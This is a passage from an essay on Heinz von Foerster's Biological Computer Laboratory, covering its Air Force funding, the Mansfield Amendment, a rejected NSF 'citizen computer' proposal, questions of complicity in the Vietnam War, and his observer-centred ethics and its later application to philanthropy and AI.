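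In September 1970 von Foerster had to answer for the book in Springfield, before a state legislative committee investigating campus unrest. Accounts of the book's contents differ a good deal. Prutzer quotes the historian Brian Clardy, who calls the witness "Hans Van Forrester" and the book a "seditious manual" with instructions for starting a riot, cheating landlords and injecting heroin. Müller mentions only complaints about obscenity and drugs, and cites as an example a survey in which readers listed interests such as "dope," "beat the system" and "Vietnam." Von Foerster went on teaching in the same way, and the next three courses of this kind also produced books written by the students.

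Von Foerster defended radical students to politicians who wanted the campuses quiet, even though his research depended on Air Force money. This suggests that the money had not bought his obedience, but it doesn't settle whether he should have taken it.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress was meanwhile making military money harder to get. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), a defence spending act that became law that November, barred the Pentagon from spending the year's funds on any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The section was named after Senator Mike Mansfield, an opponent of the war.

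Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, describes the amendment as an attempt to reduce campus unrest over the war, and Hutchinson agrees. Müller, in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, calls its effect paradoxical because a measure aimed against the war took money away from basic research but not from weapons research. If the aim was to get the military out of basic research, however, there is no paradox. The law worked, but the BCL had no civilian agency willing to take over its funding.

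The law was less severe in practice than its wording suggests. In June 1970 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, told Mansfield in *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research* that the armed services had rejected 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. The Air Force rejected 151 of 1,896, or 8 per cent, including a study of the whistling swan's migrating habits meant to prevent collisions with aircraft. Nobody had defined a "direct and apparent relationship", so each reviewer decided what it meant. Officials told the auditors that almost any project could pass with the right phrases.

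A change on Müller's list may be an example of this. Until September 1969, one of the laboratory's Air Force grants was for "Information, Communication, Multi-Valued Logic and Meaning". From October, while the defence bill was before Congress, the same grant number covered "A Mathematical System for Decision Making Machines". The lead researcher also changed, from von Foerster to the philosopher Gotthard Günther, so the new title may simply reflect new work.

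Congress relaxed the test within a year. *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only that a project have, in the Secretary of Defense's opinion, a "potential relationship" to a military function. The law also called for more government money for basic research, with a larger share going through the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency.

The timing of the grants makes it hard to blame the amendment alone for the laboratory's closure, as people often do. The Air Force planned to end nearly all its rejected projects by June 30, 1970. The BCL's two Air Force grants ran until that September, so they had probably passed the review. The Air Force then refused to renew Günther's grant but gave von Foerster a new two-year grant that ran to September 1972. When it ended, the amendment's strict wording had been gone for almost two years.

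In his second study, Müller puts more weight on a change of staff. Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, civilians in the Air Force's research office, had funded unusual work at several universities. Around the end of 1969 they lost their positions, and the Air Force closed their directorate. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a researcher at the University of Georgia, recalled that they had promised to renew his contract with more money, but on January 6, 1970, he received a telegram saying there was no money. He thought Wooster and Swanson were removed mainly because they were civilians in a military office.

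The two explanations may overlap. The telegram came five weeks after the Pentagon ordered every service to justify its research under the new law, which would have been a difficult time to run a directorate known for adventurous grants. Müller offers no document that connects the events. Still, the loss of two officials who understood the work explains better than the law does why the trouble began so suddenly and why it continued under a softer law.

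In July 1970, von Foerster wrote to Günther that he was in Washington almost every second week looking for money, but officials kept closing off the old sources of funding, and the new ones soon closed too. He called the place a "madhouse full of paranoiacs (with justification)". In this letter, at least, he treats military money as a practical rather than a moral problem.

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) fared better in the same years. Prutzer attributes this to the amendment, which AI research could satisfy and the BCL's theoretical work could not. The sponsor probably mattered too, and the BCL might have fared better with one like the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, on which much of American AI depended. The GAO found that this agency had rejected none of its own projects. The auditors doubted some of its decisions, including the one on a $9.6 million project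 to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists, which the agency had justified partly by suggesting that such tools might explain why a few fighter pilots in Korea shot down so many aircraft.

The fields had also been separating for other reasons. Umpleby dates the split to 1956, after which people who wanted to understand the brain and people who wanted useful programs had little to do with one another. *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* adds that grants were available for computer projects, whereas the BCL's work on cognition drew on philosophy and neurophysiology unfamiliar to most American funding agencies. On this view, the amendment sped up a decline that had already started.

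### A computer for citizens

Von Foerster tried to act on what he had urged in the address. On February 15, 1972, less than ten weeks after giving it, he and his colleagues asked the NSF for $917,841 over four years to build a "Citizen-Society Problem Solving Interface". They applied to a programme for research on national needs. The request came from electrical engineering but also drew on people in education, linguistics and music.

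The plan, which grew out of several related proposals, was to put terminals where people lived and worked. A citizen would type a question in ordinary language. The system would reply with the answer or a further question that led towards one, and would add the citizen's question to its database. Paul Weston, who had earlier built a machine that counted objects placed on a bed of photocells, was to work out how to store knowledge so that people could question a computer in this way. Müller says the designers assumed that any one person knows too little of what society as a whole knows.

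The address made a different complaint, that the public could not answer back. A terminal of this kind would mainly have carried knowledge to citizens. Officials might have learned what worried people from their stored questions, but only if they chose to look. Hutchinson describes the goal as a truly participatory democracy, and the applicants may well have meant it, but judging by these descriptions, their design was closer to a very good reference library.

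The NSF rejected the proposal. Müller found several anonymous reviews in von Foerster's papers, though he does not say which of the laboratory's late proposals each reviewer had read. A specialist in perception thought the machines could not handle even the known range of human mental states. A computer expert wanted a different programming language. Another reviewer, apparently a social scientist, doubted that a project mainly about the nature of cognition would be of much use to society. The harshest reviewer, who seemed to know the AI work at MIT, called the plan "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction".

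Many years later, von Foerster told Müller that their chances of success had been "extremely good". The reviewers were more accurate about the prospects in 1972. Machines that hold a useful conversation on almost any subject arrived about half a century later, and they needed more text and computing power than any laboratory then had. A reader from one of the "soft" sciences could not see how skill in computation would help with society's problems. This objection is the more serious one for the address, because it applies even to a machine that works.

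With no civilian money in prospect, the laboratory applied to the Air Force again on June 1, for $99,906. The proposal was in Weston's name, but Müller identifies von Foerster as an unnamed co-author. It concerned the same technology, now described as information processing in "higher order representations", and its title no longer mentioned citizens. This application also failed. In August von Foerster wrote that he was paying the laboratory's running costs himself, including the wages of its one remaining assistant. The following May, the last government office that had not yet refused him made clear that it did not intend to help. POINT, a Californian foundation, paid for a final course book, and he began arranging his retirement in 1974.

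### The case for complicity, and against it

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong by contributing to it or by supporting those who do it. If the American war in Vietnam was wrong, as most of the laboratory's students believed, whether von Foerster shared responsibility for it depends on what he gave the Air Force, what he knew, and whether he shared its aims. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin use roughly these tests, along with the seriousness of the wrong, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013).

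An accomplice usually contributes something to the wrongdoing, whereas von Foerster took money from the Air Force. If the money had any direct effect on the war, it was to leave the Air Force with slightly less to spend on other things. The $69,875 he requested for the first year of his last Air Force grant was about one forty-thousandth of what Congress authorised for Air Force research that year. A critic who calls him an accomplice therefore has to show that the Air Force got something in return.

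Müller's finding that the military got no useful results is the best fact in von Foerster's favour, but he could not have known this when he signed the contracts. By Heather Douglas's standard, his responsibility depends on what he could have foreseen. A machine that quickly picks out sounds or recognises images has fairly obvious military uses, and the Air Force had said what it hoped to gain from bionics. But a hospital or a telephone company could have used such machines too, and the laboratory published its work. Nobody at the BCL was as directly involved with weapons as the missile researcher whose request Wiener refused.

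The military also gained some respectability, as well as influence over people who depended on its money. One episode at Illinois shows how this influence could work. Umpleby, then a BCL student, moderated a discussion about impeaching President Nixon on PLATO, the university's network of teaching terminals. Prutzer reports that the Pentagon contacted Donald Bitzer, the head of PLATO, out of concern that a government-funded project seemed to be endorsing impeachment. At Bitzer's prompting, Umpleby deleted two of his comments. The episode did not involve a BCL grant, but von Foerster was more exposed to such pressure than Bitzer, because the university paid only a fraction of his laboratory's costs and even a secretary's wages had to come from research money.

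His defenders can say that he used this money to shelter people who opposed the war, and that refusing it would have closed the laboratory without grounding any bombers. The second point is true, but it would excuse almost anyone who works for a large organisation. In a well-known example that the philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1973, George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job in a laboratory for chemical and biological warfare, and learns that if he refuses, a keener man will take it. Williams thought that if we judge George's choice only by its results, we overlook the fact that he would be giving his working life to a project he abhors. Von Foerster's case is milder because he gave his working life to projects he loved, which is also why it is hard to find any sign that he shared the Air Force's aims.

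On balance, the charge that von Foerster was complicit in the war is weak. He took money from an institution that was doing great harm, but he gave it little or nothing it could use and had few other sources of funding. His June 1972 application to the Air Force is harder to defend than the earlier grants. American aircraft had resumed heavy bombing of North Vietnam that spring, a few months after he had urged his colleagues not to stand by. He had also already shown that he was willing to ask a civilian agency for money, so he can't have thought the Air Force was the only possible source.

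Von Foerster's principle would not have stopped him from taking military money. If competence obliges people to work on the most serious problems, and they can do so only in a laboratory, they have a strong reason to take money from whoever offers it. A scientist who asks only "What can I help with?" may never ask who is paying or what the payer wants.

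## The responsibility of the observer in his other writings

The 1972 address puts a duty on people with a particular skill. In most of his other writings, von Foerster holds everyone responsible, because everyone describes the world. He had begun to do this nine months before the address, in a talk at the University of Colorado called "Perception of the Future and the Future of Perception". He complained there that people often mistake their own relation to a thing for a property of the thing. "Spinach is green" describes spinach, whereas "spinach is good" describes a relation between spinach and the person eating it. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a mother can tell a child that spinach is good as if goodness were a property of spinach, like its colour. He thought order was a relation too. The digits 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2 look jumbled until someone points out that their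 English names are in alphabetical order. Politicians who called for "law and order" therefore still had to say which laws and what order they meant.

Some of his examples came from the war, such as "incursion" for an invasion and "food denial" for poisoning people, animals and plants. He mocked this military vocabulary while the Air Force paid for some of his research. He thought people who accept such descriptions stop seeing what is going on, and so can't tell how to act. They also forget that they can start from the future they want instead of extending the past. He made fun of futurists who predicted more cars, wider highways and bigger bombs, though he had himself extrapolated two thousand years of population growth to infinity.

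In 1973 von Foerster gave the argument a biological basis. "On Constructing a Reality", a talk to environmental designers, claims that the environment people perceive is their own invention. Each eye has a patch without receptors, yet nobody sees a hole there. About 200 people who listened to a repeated recording of the word "cogitate" reported hearing 758 other things, including "count to ten" and "cut the steak". A nerve cell signals how strong a stimulus is but not what kind, so the brain must work out colours and sounds itself. In a German lecture that spring, he described an unfinished experiment in which people tried to make sense of a four-dimensional cube from its shifting projections on a screen. Those who worked the controls usually understood within 20 to 40 minutes, while those who watched an instructor work them needed four to eight hours.

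This is good evidence that people learn to perceive by acting and that the brain fills in a great deal, but "invention" is too strong a word. The blind-spot demonstration, in which a black dot disappears from view, works only because the dot is still on the page.

He then moved to ethics. He argued that a living thing regulates itself, so it is autonomous, and that "autonomy implies responsibility", because if I alone decide how I act, I am responsible for my action. He also had to explain why someone who invents a world should believe in anyone else. He imagined a gentleman in a bowler hat who thinks that only he is real. The people this gentleman imagines resemble him, and each of them could make the same claim. The claims can't all be true, so the gentleman should give his up if he accepts the principle that a claim must hold for two people together as well as for each alone. Von Foerster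 stressed that nobody has to accept this principle, but for those who do, reality is what they share with others. He ended with the rule "Act always so as to increase the number of choices."

Von Foerster kept the older idea in the German lecture, where he went straight from autonomy to the conclusion that cyberneticians have a responsibility to help solve the social and ethical problems of their time.

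### A funder is part of the system

Von Foerster's 1974 essay "Giving with a Purpose" applied cybernetics to donors. He had been president of the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which supports anthropology, from 1963 to 1965. Shaker and Plater write in *The Cybernetics of Philanthropy* that he saw there that paying for anthropologists' work changed the cultures they studied, and that what the foundation learned from one grant affected the next. A funder is therefore a participant in what it funds, even if its staff feel neutral.

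Plater and Shaker (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Philanthropy*, describe von Foerster's scheme, in which a funder compares its goal with an observer's account of the state of society and pays organisations to narrow the gap. It works like a thermostat, with money in place of heat. The scheme is weakest at the observation, because one observer may miss what another sees, and a funder that supports only proven organisations will keep seeing the needs it already knows. Von Foerster thought this acceptable in settled times, but in changing times he thought an agency that wants to discover new needs should look for uncertainty, by making many small and varied grants and learning from the results.

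The reasoning comes from information theory, in which a result that everyone expected carries little information. If a project succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise fails, learning the outcome yields on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. That is 1 bit for a project with an even chance and 0.08 bits for one that is 99 per cent sure to succeed. But tossing a coin also yields 1 bit, so uncertainty alone can't tell a funder which risks are worth taking.

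Von Foerster had a personal interest in the argument. The essay grew out of a workshop in Washington in May 1973, when his laboratory was running out of sponsors. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund invited him to speak that October, and a senior officer, Stephen Benedict, hoped to work with him. After reading the essay, Benedict wrote that its formulae would suit only "some breed of brain that we haven't yet reached".

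### From observing to answering

Second-order cybernetics includes observers in the systems they describe. An engineer doing first-order cybernetics studies the room, the heater and the thermostat. A second-order account also includes the engineer, who chose to control the temperature rather than, say, the fuel bill. In "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", published in 1979, von Foerster called first-order cybernetics the cybernetics of observed systems and second-order cybernetics the cybernetics of observing systems.

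He began that talk with a proposition from the Chilean neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana, "Anything said is said by an observer", and added that it is also said *to* an observer. He defined objectivity as the rule that an observer's properties must not enter the description, and called it nonsense, because someone without properties couldn't describe anything. Most scientists use the word more modestly, to mean that other people can repeat the observation and get the same result. He was more persuasive about the excuses that a show of objectivity allows. In a later lecture, "Disorder/Order", he complained that journal editors change "I observed that" to "it can be observed that", which he called a way to avoid responsibility, since an "it" can't be responsible for anything.

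Von Foerster moved quickly from here to ethics. His reasoning seems to be this:

1. Every description depends partly on the person who gives it.
2. So the facts alone do not settle what that person says.
3. People must answer for what they do when they could have done otherwise.
4. So observers must answer for their descriptions, and for what they do because of them, and can't shift the blame to the facts or to orders.

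The weak point in von Foerster's argument is the step from dependence to choice. My description of a sunset depends on my eyes, but I didn't choose them, and a colour-blind witness who misreports a traffic light has done nothing wrong. Most of his biological evidence is about this kind of dependence. The argument works much better for things people control, such as the words they use and what they decide to measure. An officer who writes "food denial" in a report could have written "poisoning crops". Similarly, a person under orders still decides whether to obey, even if refusing is dangerous.

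Dependence on an observer does not by itself create a duty to help anyone. Someone who says "I watched the house burn and decided to do nothing" has taken full responsibility in this sense. Von Foerster could reply that the bystander is also a participant, whose inaction affects what happens. That makes the bystander answerable for doing nothing, but it doesn't show that doing nothing was wrong. To show that, he needs some concern for other people. In his 1973 talk, he leaves everyone free to reject the principle that brings other people into his argument, so he is inviting his listeners to accept a duty without deriving it.

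### Questions that are ours to decide

Von Foerster stated his ethics most fully in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1991), an address to family therapists in Paris around 1990. He distinguished moral codes, in which people who think they stand outside the world tell others "Thou shalt", from ethics, in which people who see themselves as part of the world can tell only themselves "I shall". Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he held that ethics can't be put into words, and he tried to leave it implicit in whatever he said. He did not fully succeed, since later in the address he recommends that people "should always try" to increase the number of choices.

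His central claim is that "only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." Whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2 is a decidable question. Anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic has to say yes, so there is nothing left to choose. Some decidable questions take centuries to answer. Von Foerster mentioned Fermat's Last Theorem, which was unproven at the time and which Andrew Wiles proved a few years later.

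Von Foerster's example of an undecidable question is how the universe began, which he considers undecidable because nobody was there to watch. This is a poor reason, since geologists have learned a good deal about how the dinosaurs died out, which nobody watched either. He gave a better one when two interviewers suggested that astrophysicists might settle the question. According to Sweeting's *Undeciding the Decidable*, he answered that people first have to choose which game to play. Within astrophysics, telescopes and spectra lead to conclusions, but nothing forces anyone to choose astrophysics. Still, people who want to predict what a telescope will show have good reasons to prefer astrophysics to a creation story.

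Population is a better example. A demographer can calculate how many people a given birth rate will produce by 2100, but not how many there ought to be. In 1960 von Foerster had called this second question secondary. By the standard of the Paris address, it is the question people are most responsible for, because only they can answer it.

Von Foerster listed the ways in which people avoid such responsibility. In a hierarchy, everyone can say they were told to do it. Politicians say they had no choice. Others appeal to objectivity, as though they were copying machines. He wanted people to say instead that they had choices and decided on this one. He seems to have applied a less strict standard in 1972, when he went back to the Air Force for money.

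### Can anyone count choices?

A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets takes away the option of riding bareheaded. Its supporters can argue that it increases choices overall, because a rider who survives a crash has decades of decisions ahead. But most riders never have a serious crash, so they lose an option without any noticeable gain. Whether the total rises depends on how to count future choices, how to allow for their probability, and whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss, and von Foerster doesn't address these questions. A ban on leaded petrol is easier to defend, since it takes one fuel from drivers and spares children brain damage. Even here, the justification is that a child's brain is more important than a choice of fuel, which can't be shown by counting choices.

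The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu found the same difficulty in 1990, when they asked how to rank menus of options by the freedom they give. They considered three conditions:

- All menus with only one option give equal freedom.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them gives more freedom.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three conditions must rank menus only by the number of options, a result they found too crude to accept. The condition about adding an option is the doubtful one. If one commuter can travel only by train and another only by blue car, they are equally unfree. If each can also use a red car, the commuter with a train and a car has more real choice than the one with two cars.

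So the rule is useful mainly as a warning against closing off other people's options without a good reason. It gives a little help to a scientist choosing a project, since it favours a cheap instrument that thousands of people can use over one that serves a single purpose. But a guided missile also gives a general a new choice, while the people it hits lose all of theirs, and the rule doesn't specify whose choices count. Von Foerster suggested a more helpful question, "Do the means justify the end?", in an interview printed with the Paris address.

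The rule is more useful to a funder, because it is a reason not to spend everything on one approach or dictate the solution in the call for proposals. But if children are dying of a disease that a vaccine reliably prevents, the funder should probably buy the vaccine. The 1974 essay allows for this, since it recommends uncertainty only to agencies looking for new needs.

### Relativism and the lone observer

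If everyone constructs a reality, it is hard to see how anyone can be mistaken. The neuroscientist Karl Pribram raised this problem after "Disorder/Order" when he asked why things in his laboratory surprised him. Von Foerster replied, "you even invent your surprises". But people who had invented their results would have no reason to be surprised by them.

His better reply is that people share reality, so a description has to stand up to other observers. This rules out private fantasy, though a whole community can still be wrong. Sweeting also warns that people may say these are *their* facts, for which they alone are responsible. They would then be avoiding responsibility while appearing to take it, because nobody else could hold them to account. People can use von Foerster's own language as an excuse in this way, and he says little to prevent it.

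Sweeting, a design researcher at the University of Brighton, also finds that these ideas have proved "easier to quote than to extend". The Paris text is a talk, and much of its argument depends on rhetoric. The idea that ethics can't be put into words has not encouraged anyone to develop it either. A sentence that people can read in many ways is easy to agree with and hard to test, but von Foerster's admirers see a similar openness as a strength. In *Foreword*, from a memorial issue of a cybernetics journal, Brier and Glanville praised the tiny "crystals" into which he distilled his messages, which readers can see from many perspectives.

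The more serious criticism is that von Foerster's ethics centres on the individual. Many injustices persist without anyone making a fresh decision, because people follow rules that seem settled. Sweeting therefore proposes "undeciding the decidable", which means treating the framework behind a settled question as something people chose and could choose again. For example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees only in Euclid's geometry. On a globe, a triangle can have three right angles. Someone who learns this and goes back to Euclid's geometry has now chosen it. Similarly, professionals who work under a code of practice are responsible for following it but not for its contents, while the people who write it have to decide whom it protects and which values come first. Sweeting wants the professionals to ask those questions too. He also reads "choices" as acts of choosing, so following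 the rule means increasing the number of decisions people make rather than the number of options available.

This is an improvement. By this standard, an engineer on a military grant should ask why the Air Force is paying for research on hearing, a question missing from the 1972 address. But it can't be a general rule either. A surgical team that reconsidered its safety checklist before every operation would make many more decisions and probably harm more patients. Sweeting accepts that time is limited in practice and that many frameworks exist for good reasons, so people still have to judge which ones to reconsider.

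### The philanthropy essay in 2026

In a July 2026 article on the website HistPhil, Shaker and Plater bring the idea of the responsible observer back to grantmaking. They connect it with participatory grantmaking, in which the people a grant should help have a say in how to spend it, and give the Ford Foundation's BUILD programme as an example of work von Foerster would have approved of. But they found no evidence that any funder considered using his model after the Rockefeller Brothers Fund lost interest, so these resemblances probably don't come from his influence.

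Plater and Shaker also apply von Foerster's ethics to artificial intelligence. In their view, funders who use AI remain part of the communities they support, and people remain responsible for the inferences and actions that follow. In their earlier paper, they suggest that AI could help funders find overlooked groups, but warn that it could also repeat old biases or produce fake applicants. A program trained on a foundation's past successes would tend to recommend more of the same, which is the habit von Foerster criticised in 1974. A programme officer who then said that the computer had chosen the grants would be avoiding responsibility in the same way as someone who says "I was told to do it".
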